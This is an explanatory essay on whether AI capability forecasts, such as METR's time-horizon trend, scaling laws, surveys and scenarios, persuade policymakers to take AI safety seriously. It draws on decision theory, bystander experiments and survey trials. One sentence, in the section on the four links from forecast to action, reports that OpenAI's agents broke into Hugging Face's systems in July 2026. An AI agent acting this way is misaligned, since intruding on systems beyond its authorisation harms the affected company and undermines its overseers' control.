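# Do forecasts of AI capability make policymakers and researchers take AI safety seriously?

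## What capability forecasts are and how they might change minds

AI safety is the field that tries to make AI systems behave as their developers intend and to limit the harm they cause. Some of its work deals with faults in products already on sale, but much of it deals with systems that nobody has built yet. People who want others to take those concerns seriously have often begun with a capability forecast, which is a statement of what AI systems will be able to do by a given date, or of how likely that is. Since about 2018, some AI researchers have argued that measuring AI progress and extrapolating from it is the way to persuade politicians and other researchers that safety deserves their attention. Danny Hernandez, then a research scientist at OpenAI, told Koehler, Wiblin and Harris (2020), in *Danny Hernandez on forecasting and the drivers of AI progress*, that he wanted to ground the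 debate in measurements because people otherwise "talk past each other".

Capability forecasts tend to appear alongside risk forecasts, which are statements of how likely AI is to cause a given harm. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reported several recent warnings, including both kinds of forecast. One was a capability forecast from Daniel Kokotajlo, who directs a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project. He expected an "intelligence explosion" in 2027, meaning a period in which AI systems rapidly build better AI systems. Another was a risk forecast from Paul Christiano, a member of OpenAI's board who was speaking for himself. He saw a "reasonable chance" of a disaster within six months that kills very large numbers of people or topples the government. Deriving Christiano's forecast from Kokotajlo's would require additional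 premises about who will control the systems, which safeguards will hold and how the systems will behave.

People who agree on a capability forecast can still disagree about risk. If $C$ is the arrival of some capability and $H$ is a harm that requires it, then $P(H) = P(C) \times P(H \mid C)$. Two people might agree that the capability has an 80% chance of arriving by 2030, but one puts the chance of harm, given the capability, at 1% and the other at 20%. Their risk forecasts are then 0.8% and 16%, and a better capability forecast would do nothing to settle the disagreement, because it is about $P(H \mid C)$.

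Demonstrations and incidents might also make people worry, and neither involves a forecast. A demonstration directly shows what a current system can do. For example, a researcher might have a model find a security flaw in front of an audience. An incident is an event outside a planned test in which an AI system caused harm or exceeded its authorisation. Measurements of current ability are similar to demonstrations, and they become forecasts only when someone extrapolates from them to future systems.

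### The main kinds of forecast

The simplest method is trend extrapolation, which assumes that a past trend will continue. The trend may be in what AI systems can do or in an input to AI progress, such as computation. Hernandez and his colleagues at OpenAI, for example, had found that companies were using about 300,000 times more computation to train the best systems than in 2012. Hernandez told Koehler and colleagues that saying "this line continues", with some idea of what would stop it, is among the most reliable ways to forecast, and that people accept it more readily than a judgement from a panel of skilled forecasters. The method's weakness is that the chosen trend may not directly measure what people want to predict. A trend in computing power, for example, doesn't directly show what a model trained with that power will be able to do.

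Scaling laws are more exact about a narrower quantity. A scaling law is a fitted formula that gives a model's error from its size, its data or its computing power. For size, the form that Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published in 2020 is

$$L(N) = \left(\frac{N_c}{N}\right)^{\alpha}$$

Here $L$ is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next piece of text, and $N$ is the number of parameters, the values inside the model that training adjusts. Researchers estimate the constants $N_c$ and $\alpha$ from models they have already trained. $N_c$ is the size at which the formula would give a loss of exactly 1, and $\alpha$ governs how quickly the loss falls as the model grows. Taking logarithms turns the formula into a straight line with slope $-\alpha$, so researchers can fit it on small models and predict the loss of a large one before training it. With an illustrative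 $\alpha$ of 0.1, a model ten times larger has a loss about 0.79 times as high, provided that data and computing power do not run short. But policymakers need to know what a model can do, such as whether it can write a working cyberattack, and they cannot tell that from the loss, which is an average over a great deal of text.

Surveys and tournaments rely on human judgement instead of a curve. In an expert survey, researchers ask specialists when they expect AI to reach a stated level, or how probable it is by a given year. A person's answer is called their timeline. In a forecasting tournament, participants put probabilities on precisely worded questions, and the organisers score the forecasts once the outcomes are known. Some tournaments recruit superforecasters, people with unusually good records on earlier questions. Both methods can cover questions for which no curve exists, including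 questions about risk. But readers have to take more on trust, because they usually see a number without the reasoning behind it.

A scenario is a detailed story of one possible future, such as *AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in 2025. Unlike a probability, a scenario can show how one development would lead to another. Each added detail makes the whole story less likely to come true as written, but may well make it more convincing to a reader. Scenarios also use the other methods; for example, their dates are often based on an extrapolated trend.

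### METR's time horizon

The trend that forecasters have used most in recent years comes from METR, a nonprofit of about 30 people in Berkeley, California. According to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?*, its founders wanted an outside body to test the leading models credibly and show citizens and governments how fast AI was advancing. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains why this was hard to measure. AI models learn to ace each new benchmark, or test of ability, soon after it appears. Researchers then write a harder one whose scores can't be compared with the old one's, so nobody can plot a single trend across ten years of results.

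METR's way round this was to measure the difficulty of every task in human time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where it posts new measurements, describes the procedure. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt the tasks, which come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. It runs each AI model six times on every task. It then fits a curve for the chance of success as a function of the human time $t$, which one can write as

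$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{b}}$$

where $b$ sets how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer. When $t = h$ the chance is one half, so $h$ is the 50% time horizon: the length of task, in skilled-human time, that the model completes half the time. A stricter success rate gives a shorter horizon. For Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the AI company Anthropic, the 50% figure is at least around sixteen hours, while Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, reads the 80% figure as four.

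METR's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human would take, that a model completes about half the time. People misread it as how long a model can run unattended, or assume that the model has an even chance on every task of that length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, but METR found that it always succeeded on about a third of tasks of roughly that length, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human in the comparison is closer to a new hire or a freelancer than to someone who knows the project.

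METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), estimated that the time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) added that the pace may have quickened to a doubling every four months in 2024. Any extrapolation depends heavily on which of these rates it uses.

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, and METR estimated its time horizon at about 12 hours. Reaching a working month, or about 167 hours, would take $\log_2(167/12) \approx 3.8$ doublings. That would take about 15 months at four months per doubling, until the spring of 2027, or about 27 months at seven months per doubling, until the spring of 2028.

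The starting point is shakier than the doubling time. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 as 5.3 to 66 hours. Running the same sum from each end of that interval gives:

| Starting horizon | Doublings to 167 hours | If it doubles every 4 months | If it doubles every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.3 hours | 5.0 | 20 months | 35 months |
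| 12 hours | 3.8 | 15 months | 27 months |
| 66 hours | 1.3 | 5 months | 9 months |

So the same method, applied to the same model, can give any date from the summer of 2026 to about the start of 2029. In January 2026, Cotra, who works at METR, extrapolated the long-run trend to a horizon of a little under 20 hours by the end of the year, then raised her median guess to 24 hours in case progress had sped up. By early March, after Opus 4.6 had been measured, she thought that guess was much too low, though she warned readers not to take the 12-hour figure literally.

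The interval is so wide because METR was running out of hard tasks. To place a model on the scale, METR needs tasks the model fails, and Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest in the collection. METR (2026) had also measured human completion times for only 5 of the 31 long tasks. In May 2026 METR added a notice to its chart saying that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. A working month of 167 hours is more than three doublings beyond that limit.

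METR has since changed the tasks, and the 16-hour warning applied to the older collection. METR's November 2026 update is *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". It includes far longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some abilities kept growing exponentially in the update, but the models did worse on work that called for judgement. When METR asked the models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful.

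Time horizons may also be an uneven measure of capability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises evenly with each doubling of human time. He found that difficulty hardly rises between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take 30, so a model's time horizon can grow from 3 minutes to 30 far more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Some of the past doublings therefore probably required little improvement in capability.

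The gap between test tasks and real work may be the larger problem. Naam calculates from the companies' own records that AI models reach 80% success on internal research tasks of about nine minutes at Google and sixteen at OpenAI, less than a thirtieth as long as an extrapolation on METR's scale would suggest. He adjusted the OpenAI figure himself, and some gap was to be expected, since an expert finishes a familiar job much faster than METR's contractors would. But OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that success on its two-to-four-hour research tasks doubled from 23% to 46% between March and October 2026. The worked example therefore supports only the claim that, if the trend holds, models will soon complete about half of the well-specified software tasks that take a capable newcomer a month, which does not mean they could do a month of anyone's actual job.

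### Four links from forecast to action

A forecast about software tasks can affect a law or a research budget only if it reaches someone, that person believes it, the belief raises concern about safety, and the concern leads to action. For example, if a forecaster publishes an estimate that AI will handle month-long software tasks by the spring of 2028, a legislator on a technology committee might never see it, or might see it and not believe it.

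The legislator may never hear of it. METR's study of how fast Anthropic was improving its models came out on November 5, 2026, when, as Mother Jones notes, the midterm elections dominated the news. METR's time-horizon chart is much better known. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes a Google DeepMind engineer who called the chart many people's introduction to the case that AI will matter a great deal.

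If the estimate does reach her, an adviser may tell her to ignore it, as Witkin would. He argues that METR's tasks are contrived and its sample of human testers is small and biased. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that a 50% success rate is no measure of reliability, which he regards as the main weakness of these systems. Anthropic had redacted the most important evidence from its study. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, reports that the study nevertheless changed the minds of some experts who had thought self-improving AI was further off, while a sceptic whom Mother Jones quotes found that it was "missing too much".

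A legislator who fully believes a capability forecast may welcome it. If AI could complete month-long software tasks at low cost, her district might gain growth and new firms, and she might vote for cheaper electricity for data centres. The Indian Express describes a similar response in the industry, with investors poring over METR's chart, AI companies competing for higher scores on it, and hundreds of billions of dollars going into data centres and chips in the hope that the curve keeps rising. This is a journalist's reading of motives, but it suggests that people can fully believe a capability forecast and conclude that they should build faster.

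Or she may be frightened and still do nothing. There may be no bill to vote for, or her party may oppose it. Her estimate of the risk may also be below her decision boundary, the probability at which she would act differently. If she would defy her party only if she thought the chance of catastrophe was at least 10%, a forecast that raised her estimate from 1% to 5% would not change her vote.

Losses compound across the four links. If half of the people made it through each link, about 6% of the intended audience would act. Nobody has measured the real proportions, but this illustration shows why evidence about one link can't substitute for evidence about another. An experiment in which readers report more worry after seeing a forecast tests the third link but not the fourth.

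One question is whether people can come to take AI safety seriously without a forecast. An argument, a demonstration, an incident or a respected colleague might persuade them. OpenAI reports that the working weeks its researchers recorded on safety and alignment rose by 77% between January and September 2026, and that growth sped up after its response to a July incident in which its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Forecasts may have played a part even there, since researchers who had heard them for years may have interpreted the incident in light of them. A second question is whether people who believe a forecast act on it. Answering it requires looking at what believers did next, including those who did nothing. Counting only people who acted and later cited a forecast would make forecasts look far more influential than they are.

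## The argument that decision-makers need forecasts, and the objections to it

Hernandez argued for forecasts by describing a dispute that neither side could win. Some people said AI was the most important technology anyone was working on and that everybody should give it a lot of attention. Others preferred to discuss what AI could already do, and thought speculating about its future was unscientific. He told Koehler and colleagues that the first group was talking about future AI and the second about present AI, and that a non-expert would struggle to judge between them.

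People who distrust speculation can accept a measured trend because its data points describe systems that already exist, and people who want to discuss the future can extend the line. Politicians can also check the trend. According to Clearer Thinking, a podcast that also interviewed Hernandez, the computing power behind the largest training runs grew tenfold a year between 2012 and 2017. An aide who knows nothing about neural networks can work out that five and a half years of growth at that rate gives roughly OpenAI's 300,000-fold increase, and can look up a newer system to see whether the trend continued.

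The aide still can't check whether computing power was the right thing to measure. AI progress has no metric comparable to a company's profit, and Hernandez called it one of the fuzzier things he had ever tried to measure.

A politician without a trend to consult has to decide which experts to believe, and Hernandez thought this was nearly the whole problem of leadership. Ideally the politician would compare the experts' past predictions, but urgent decisions rarely allow time for experts to build a track record. OpenAI published its measurements in short posts that any decision-maker could read, and two of Hernandez's colleagues, Greg Brockman and Jack Clark, testified on AI to congressional committees. Witnesses can show legislators a chart, but we can't tell from the testimony whether the legislators believed it.

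Better measurements have not ended the disagreement. In an interview with Wiblin, Ajeya Cotra described people who still expect the next 25 or 50 years to go much like the last 25 or 50. She thinks there is a good chance that by 2050 the world will differ from today's as much as today's differs from the hunter-gatherer era. Looking at the same charts may well get both groups talking about the same subject, but they can still disagree about whether a trend will continue and what would follow if it did.

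### Lead time

The other main reason for wanting a forecast is that safeguards take time to build, so anyone who waits until a dangerous capability exists may be years late. If a capability will arrive in $T$ years and the safeguard takes $B$ years to build, the work has to start within $T - B$ years.

Nobody knows $T$, and a careful planner shouldn't just use the middle estimate. In his 2021 essay series *The Most Important Century*, Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, estimated when AI could transform the world by automating scientific and technological progress. He put the chance at more than 10% by 2036 and about 50% by 2060. If the safeguards take 15 years, a reader in 2021 who looked only at the 2060 date would have thought they could wait 24 years before starting, while one who wanted a 90% chance of being ready would have had to start at once.

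Hernandez illustrated the value of long-range forecasts with Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. He said that someone in the 1960s who knew the trend would continue for a long time could have predicted the internet and smartphones and made 30- or 40-year investments in basic science. But he chose that trend knowing that it had lasted. Passenger aircraft had also been getting steadily faster, and someone in the 1960s who extended that trend would have planned for faster flights than airlines offer today.

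Lead time can also be a reason to care less about the exact date. Yudkowsky (2017), in *There's no fire alarm for artificial general intelligence* (usually meaning AI that can do most mental work about as well as people can), borrows a comparison from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. If astronomers saw an alien spaceship that would land in thirty years, people would start thinking about it today. Yudkowsky, who has argued since the early 2000s that AI is dangerous, adds that anyone who proposes to wait should have a schedule of which preparations to begin and when, and that someone without one is probably procrastinating.

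If the work should start now whether the aliens are five or thirty years away, disagreement about the date shouldn't delay it. The date still affects which work to do first. A government with thirty years could train a new generation of researchers, while one with five would have to rely on the researchers and methods it already had. The argument also depends on $B$, and people who disagree about how hard AI safety is will disagree about $B$ at least as much as about $T$.

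### Decision boundaries and triggers

Hernandez thought people spent too much time arguing about how likely an event was and too little asking how likely it would have to be to change their decision. People who disagree about whether a disaster has a 1% or a 20% chance may still agree that a modest precaution is worth taking at 1%, in which case they don't need to settle the disagreement before acting.

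For a simple precaution the boundary is easy to calculate. Let $c$ be its cost, $L$ the loss if the disaster happens, and $r$ the fraction of the loss that the precaution prevents. It pays for itself when $p \times r \times L > c$, so the boundary is

$$p^{*} = \frac{c}{rL}$$

A \$1bn precaution that would cut a \$1tn loss from a disaster by 1% would save \$10bn if the disaster happened. It is therefore worth buying only if the chance of the disaster is above 10%.

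| Change in the estimated chance | Expected saving before | Expected saving after | Effect on the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% to 5% | \$0.2bn | \$0.5bn | None: still not worth \$1bn |
| 8% to 12% | \$0.8bn | \$1.2bn | Now worth buying |
| 30% to 60% | \$3bn | \$6bn | None: already worth buying |

The largest change in belief, from 30% to 60%, does not change this decision, but a rise from 8% to 12% does. A forecaster who hopes to influence a decision therefore needs to know roughly at what probability it would change.

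Koehler objected that people can't simply choose their boundary, because it depends on costs and effects they may not know either. Under the formula, if the precaution prevented 5% of the loss instead of 1%, the boundary would fall from 10% to 2%, and research on how well the precaution works could then change more decisions than a better forecast would. The size of the loss matters just as much. For a loss of \$100tn, roughly a year of the world's economic output, the boundary is 0.1%. People who accept that figure would buy the precaution on almost any forecast, so they gain little from debating whether the chance is 2% or 12%.

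The $p$ in the formula is a forecast of risk, so someone who thinks a capability has only a 5% chance of causing the disaster will never reach a 10% boundary, even if she becomes certain that the capability is coming.

Hernandez applied the same idea to careers. Suppose AI might do the work of an Einstein or a Turing, or help many more people do such work. He asked whether a 1% chance of that within ten years would be enough to make someone want to work on AI, or whether it would take 10%. He thought people could answer by introspection, because they choose their own threshold. Only their later behaviour can show whether they keep to it.

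A trigger works like a decision boundary, but it uses an event anyone can observe. Hernandez gave the example of the political scientist Allan Dafoe, who he said had decided to ignore AI until a machine won at the board game Go, and then to start working on AI policy. AlphaGo, built by the AI company DeepMind, beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Koehler objected that when the event comes, a person can decide it wasn't so impressive after all. Hernandez agreed and suggested treating a trigger as an 80% or 90% commitment. Without a trigger, he said, people tend to assume they had expected each new development all along.

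This is a second-hand story about one man, and he was already interested enough in AI to set himself a trigger. But it suggests a way to act without a forecast, because Dafoe could decide what he would do once a machine had won at Go without knowing when that would happen. Some laws and company policies now work in a similar way, imposing extra duties once an AI system reaches a capability threshold.

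### Predicting the outcome without the date

Yudkowsky argues that people shouldn't wait for a reliable date, because there won't be one. He thinks people can sometimes say something useful about what a technology will do whenever it arrives, but can rarely say confidently when it will arrive more than a year or two ahead. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and two years later they flew. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, and three years later he supervised one.

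Yudkowsky thinks that people who say a breakthrough is "fifty years" away often mean "I don't see how to do it", and that not seeing how feels the same whether the breakthrough is fifty years off or two. He also argues that the breakthrough depends on the few people who know most, so everyone else is judging from outdated knowledge. He once tested this on a conference panel of well-known AI researchers, most of whom had agreed that AGI was very far off, by asking for the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years.

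After a silence, two of them offered tentative answers. One was a robot that could empty a dishwasher without breaking anything. The other was a score of 80% or 90% on Winograd schemas, sentences that test whether a system can work out what a pronoun refers to. At the time, the best systems scored between 50% and 60%, and within months a new paper reported about 70%.

Yudkowsky chose these stories because the experts were surprised. He admits that people also said flight was decades away when it really was. Measuring how often experts are wrong would require all their forecasts, including the ones that came true. Wright and Fermi were also judging by how hard the problem felt, so their mistakes are more relevant to expert surveys than to trend extrapolation.

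Yudkowsky has better evidence about surveys. Katja Grace and colleagues asked 352 machine-learning researchers when machines would outdo people at everything. Researchers asked about every *task* gave a 50% chance within 44 years, while those asked about every *occupation* gave a 50% chance within 121 years. The two questions mean nearly the same thing, and Yudkowsky concludes that the researchers were producing numbers for something they could not estimate. A commenter on his essay offered a less damning explanation, that the second group had just estimated when machines would be able to do a series of easier jobs and had given each a later date than the last. Either way, a politician who saw only one of these numbers would have been badly misled about how sure the experts were. According to 80,000 Hours, Grace treats such guesses as only weak evidence, but thinks that better methods may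 exist and that anticipating advances in AI could be among the most important projects there are.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares took the separation of outcome and date further in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that we can predict that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone, even if we don't know when somebody will build it, just as we can predict that an ice cube in hot water will melt, even if we don't know where each molecule will go. The comparison shows that a prediction about an outcome doesn't always need a date, but the prediction about ice rests on long experience, which nobody has with superintelligence. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) replied to critics of their own work, who say it will destroy the world. The title's charge of unfalsifiability is a serious one for a prediction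 like Yudkowsky and Soares's. Unlike a forecast with a date, which can turn out to be wrong before the disaster, a prediction only about what happens after superintelligence arrives gives a doubtful politician nothing to check until then.

Even people who accept the whole argument need some idea of timing before they will act on it. Astronomers are confident that the Sun will eventually make the Earth uninhabitable, but governments don't prepare for this because it is about a billion years away. So a forecast seems necessary in a weak sense. People have to believe that the capability might arrive soon enough for their decisions to matter, but they can believe this without deciding whether it will arrive in 2030 or 2045.

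### Policies that don't need a forecast

A government could also look for policies that make sense whichever forecast is right. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, recommend roughly this in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They think people disagree too deeply about AI's future for policy to depend on any one view. They favour resilience, which means making society better able to notice and absorb harms, including ones nobody predicted.

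A made-up example shows how this differs from a bet on fast progress. Suppose that a rule requiring companies to report AI incidents costs \$50m and is worth \$100m if progress is slow and \$2bn if it is fast. The rule is worth having however likely fast progress is, so no forecast could change the decision. Now suppose that a licensing system for large training runs costs \$5bn and is worth nothing if progress is slow and \$50bn if it is fast. The system is worth having only if the probability of fast progress is above 10%, so a legislator has to judge how likely fast progress is.

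If many useful policies are like the reporting rule, a legislature can do a lot without settling when AGI will arrive. It's less clear that these policies would be enough. Measures that help in every future tend to be modest, and the people most worried about AI think modest measures would fail in the future they fear. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that drastic measures are dangerous too. Restricting who can have powerful AI, for example, concentrates power and leaves everyone dependent on a few people being careful. They also expect AI to take decades to spread through the economy, which would give institutions time to adapt. That is also a forecast, though about the use of AI rather than its abilities, and if it is wrong, relying on gradual adaptation looks much weaker.

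These policies also make action a less reliable sign of concern. A legislator might vote for incident reporting because she worries about fraud or faulty products, while thinking that talk of catastrophe is silly. People who want the law would count her vote as a success, but we couldn't infer from it whether anyone had persuaded her to take the larger risks seriously.

### Smoke, alarms and embarrassment

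People can see a warning, half believe it and still not act. Yudkowsky explains this with an experiment from Latane and Darley (1968), *Group Inhibition of Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*. They let smoke into a room where students were filling in questionnaires, either alone or in groups of three. According to a psychology textbook hosted by the college CNM, 75% of the students who were alone reported the smoke within four minutes. By then only 12% of the groups had reported it, and in the end someone reported it in only three of the eight groups.

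If each member of a three-person group had acted as students did when alone, the chance that at least one of them would report the smoke was $1 - 0.25^3$, or about 98%. All eight groups would probably have reported it, but only three did. Eight groups are too few to say precisely how often groups fail, but the difference is far too large to be due to chance.

In another version, each student sat with two actors who pretended not to care about the smoke, and only 10% of the students reported it. The 10% is a share of individuals, while the earlier three in eight is a share of groups, so the two can't be compared directly. If the members of a group acted independently, each would need only about a 14% chance of reporting the smoke for someone to report it in three-eighths of the groups. Real strangers therefore discouraged one another almost as much as the actors did.

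The usual explanation is pluralistic ignorance. Nobody wants to look panicky, so everyone acts calm while checking how the others are reacting, and so sees only calm people. *Bystander Apathy*, an essay on the same research, adds diffusion of responsibility, in which each person hopes that someone else will go first. The textbook also mentions a simpler factor, which is that groups were slower to notice the smoke. Students who were alone noticed it in about 5 seconds, while in a typical group nobody noticed it for more than 20 seconds. That delay may matter, but it is too short to explain why people sat in smoke for minutes.

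Yudkowsky argues that fire alarms get people to leave by creating common knowledge rather than by providing better evidence of fire. Most alarms are false, so an alarm is weaker evidence than smoke under the door, yet people who would sit through smoke get up for an alarm. When it rings, everyone knows about it and knows that everyone else knows, so nobody looks foolish for leaving.

He expects no such alarm for AGI, because people can always dispute a sign by deciding that the latest achievement was easier than it looked. When IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, much of what researchers learned was that a machine could play chess without much general intelligence. *What is an “AGI fire alarm”?* lists other milestones that people once proposed as signs, including Go, the Turing test, creating art and driving cars. AI has since passed them without wide agreement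 that AGI was close.

If Yudkowsky is right, a better forecast gives people more evidence of danger without removing what keeps them from acting. As a test, he asks readers to imagine that they think AGI has a 50% chance of arriving within some number of years, and that they feel too uncertain to act. He then asks them to imagine that everyone else on Earth also believes it is 50%, and that everyone agrees on what people should do at 50%. If acting now feels much easier, uncertainty about the date wasn't what was holding them back.

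Researchers could test this by showing one group of legislators a forecast, showing another group the same forecast along with the news that most of their colleagues believe it, and seeing which group does more in response. If the second group did much more, the result would support Yudkowsky and suggest that advocates should spend less effort on making forecasts precise and more on making them openly shared.

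Grace (2021), who led the survey described above, replied in the essay *Beyond fire alarms*. She agrees that fear of looking scared probably makes people less cautious, but doubts that real fire alarms remove that fear. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, people surrounded by unconcerned actors stayed in their seats even though an alarm was also ringing. In another film, people who heard an alarm waited until a person in a vest told them to go, then left readily. She thinks alarms work in several ways, such as by waking people who are asleep, making an unbearable noise and giving people in authority a reason to order everyone out.

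On her account, concern about a danger usually builds gradually as evidence accumulates and a few people risk embarrassment by speaking first. Embarrassment slows this process but doesn't stop it. A few biologists objected to experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms, and their concern spread and led to the Asilomar conference while other scientists still disagreed. In 1976 the US National Academy of Sciences reported strong support for the theory that certain industrial gases were destroying the ozone layer, and several countries then banned some uses of those gases.

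Scientists did not discover the ozone hole over Antarctica until 1985, so governments based the early bans on a forecast, without an alarm or a visible disaster. Chemists could explain how the damage would happen, though, and the first bans were mainly on aerosol sprays, which manufacturers could replace fairly cheaply. The decision boundary discussed earlier was therefore low. Grace also relies on a handful of cases that she remembered, as Yudkowsky did with flight and fission, and people tend to remember the warnings that somebody heeded.

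Grace's essay describes a social use for forecasts that Yudkowsky's leaves out. A person who says "AI seems scary to me" exposes her own judgement to criticism. She risks less if she can point to outside evidence, such as a model that writes code, or a survey in which the median machine-learning researcher gave a 5% chance that AI destroys the world or does something equally bad. A forecast can help in this way even if it isn't very accurate, as long as it comes from somebody respectable. This is useful to a nervous legislator, but it is also slightly worrying, because a bad forecast from a famous name would provide the same cover. Grace thinks that Stephen Hawking calling AI a problem was more like a fire alarm than AlphaGo was.

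She also points out that it's easier to be cautious on someone else's behalf, from a distance and ahead of time. People who write a building's evacuation rules don't look frightened, and neither do those who later follow them, because they are only obeying the rules. Dafoe's trigger had some of the same advantage, since he made the decision before there was anything to be embarrassed about.

A summary of *Beyond fire alarms* on the forum LessWrong notes that Grace suspects something broader than embarrassment, but that many of her explanations still predict less caution when other people are watching. The two therefore agree on more than their titles suggest. As the evidence grows, though, Yudkowsky expected people to stay in roughly the same state of confusion until very near the end, while Grace expected concern and action to ratchet upwards. The experiment with students in a smoky room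 can't test this disagreement, but the record of what researchers and governments have done since can.

### When a rival believes the same forecast

A company that believes powerful AI is close has a reason to be careful, but it also has a reason to build it before its competitors do. Its situation differs from that of people in a burning building, who all want to get out, because the developer that keeps going longest may win something valuable.

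A simple model shows how a forecast can change a company's best choice. Two companies compete for a prize, and each can work carefully or speed up. If they make the same choice, each has a 50% chance of winning. If only one speeds up, its chance rises to 80%. Each company that speeds up also creates a risk of accidents, which costs each of the two companies \$60bn on average. The table gives each company's expected result in billions of dollars, first when they think the prize is worth \$100bn and then after a capability forecast convinces them that it is worth \$300bn.

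| What the companies do | Prize of \$100bn | Prize of \$300bn |
|---|---|---|
| Both work carefully | 50 each | 150 each |
| Only one speeds up | 20 for the fast one, −40 for the careful one | 180 for the fast one, 0 for the careful one |
| Both speed up | −70 each | 30 each |

Each company does better by being careful if the prize is smaller and by speeding up if it is larger, whatever the other does. With the larger prize, both therefore speed up and end up worse off, getting \$30bn when they could have had \$150bn. This happens even though both companies understood and believed the forecast, took the danger into account and responded sensibly.

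The forecast doesn't have to have this effect. Speeding up raises a company's chance of winning by 30 percentage points, so it pays only when 30% of the prize exceeds the company's own expected loss from accidents it might cause. With a \$300bn prize, that means a loss below \$90bn. If the companies also saw a risk forecast that raised each one's expected loss from \$60bn to \$100bn, both would go back to being careful. A capability forecast alone tends to make the prize look bigger, so people who publish one without discussing risk may be encouraging the race they want to prevent. The companies' calculation also leaves out harm to everyone else. A company could be convinced that an accident would cost the public a trillion dollars and still speed up if it didn't expect to pay.

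The same reasoning applies to countries, and some people in Washington came to see AI forecasts as a reason to race. We can't tell from the model how common that response is. It depends on how large people think the prize is, how much of the harm they expect to bear, and whether they trust their rivals. We can only learn those things by looking at what people did after they came to believe a forecast.

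Hernandez had little to offer on this problem in 2020. When Koehler worried that faster progress in AI hardware would leave less time for safety research, Hernandez answered that a similar argument would count against most AI research. He said that a world able to coordinate to slow AI down sounded amazing, but that it was so far away that he generally left it out of his thinking. His case for forecasts therefore has a gap, because measurements might convince every decision-maker that AI matters and still leave each of them with good reason to go faster.

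In the example, a penalty of more than \$30bn for speeding up would make both companies careful again. Both would be better off with it, and if they believed the same forecast, they might even ask for it together. But somebody would need to be able to detect when a company was speeding up and have the power to enforce the penalty.

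## Randomised experiments with the public and with legislators

People who expect powerful AI soon may also worry about it more, but the forecast may not be the cause, because anxious people may look for alarming forecasts and believe them easily. Researchers can test whether a forecast causes worry by choosing at random who sees it. The two groups are then alike on average, so if one ends up more worried than chance would explain, the forecast is the likely cause.

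The trials that come closest to testing AI forecasts are about jobs. Someone who worries about automation may still have no interest in AI safety, because a system can put people out of work while doing what its developers intended. But unlike most other studies, these trials separately measure whether a prediction about AI can change what people expect, how much they worry and what they want governments to do.

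### Does an earlier date worry people more?

In March 2024, Anil Menon of UC Merced and Baobao Zhang of Syracuse University randomly assigned 2,440 US adults to a control group or to one of three short texts. In each text, experts predicted that machine learning and robotics could replace workers in many professions, from software engineers and legal clerks to teachers and nurses. The texts dated the job losses from "transformative AI" to 2026, 2030 or 2060. Participants then estimated when machines would take over their own jobs and other people's, rated how worried they were, and gave their views on several policies.

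Shorter timelines generally didn't make people more concerned about losing jobs, according to the abstract of Menon and Zhang's *Future Shock or Future Shrug* (UC Merced, 2025). They also didn't raise support for limiting automation, retraining workers or a universal basic income, which is a regular payment to everyone. Taken together, the three groups that read a forecast of AI taking jobs were more concerned about technological unemployment than the control group, but they didn't support the policies any more than it did.

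The university's news article is harder to interpret. UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) begins by reporting that shorter timelines made people slightly more anxious, and later reports that only the 2060 forecast raised worry significantly. Some arithmetic shows how both could be true. If the four groups were equal in size, each had about 610 people. For two groups of $n_1$ and $n_2$ people, the smallest difference that counts as statistically significant, meaning that chance would produce one that large less than one time in twenty, is about

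$$1.96 \times \sqrt{\frac{1}{n_1} + \frac{1}{n_2}}$$

The threshold is about 0.11 standard deviations when one forecast group is compared with the control group, and about 0.09 when all 1,830 readers are compared with the control group. The standard deviation measures how much people's answers vary.

Suppose the forecasts for 2026 and 2030 each raised worry by 0.08 standard deviations and the forecast for 2060 raised it by 0.13. The 2060 group would be the only individual group to differ significantly from the control group, though the three groups pooled would also differ significantly, with an average increase of about 0.10. But the 2026 and 2060 groups would differ from each other by only 0.05, which could easily be chance. So the results don't establish that a distant forecast worries people more than a near one, though they are evidence against the idea that a closer date makes people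 much more worried.

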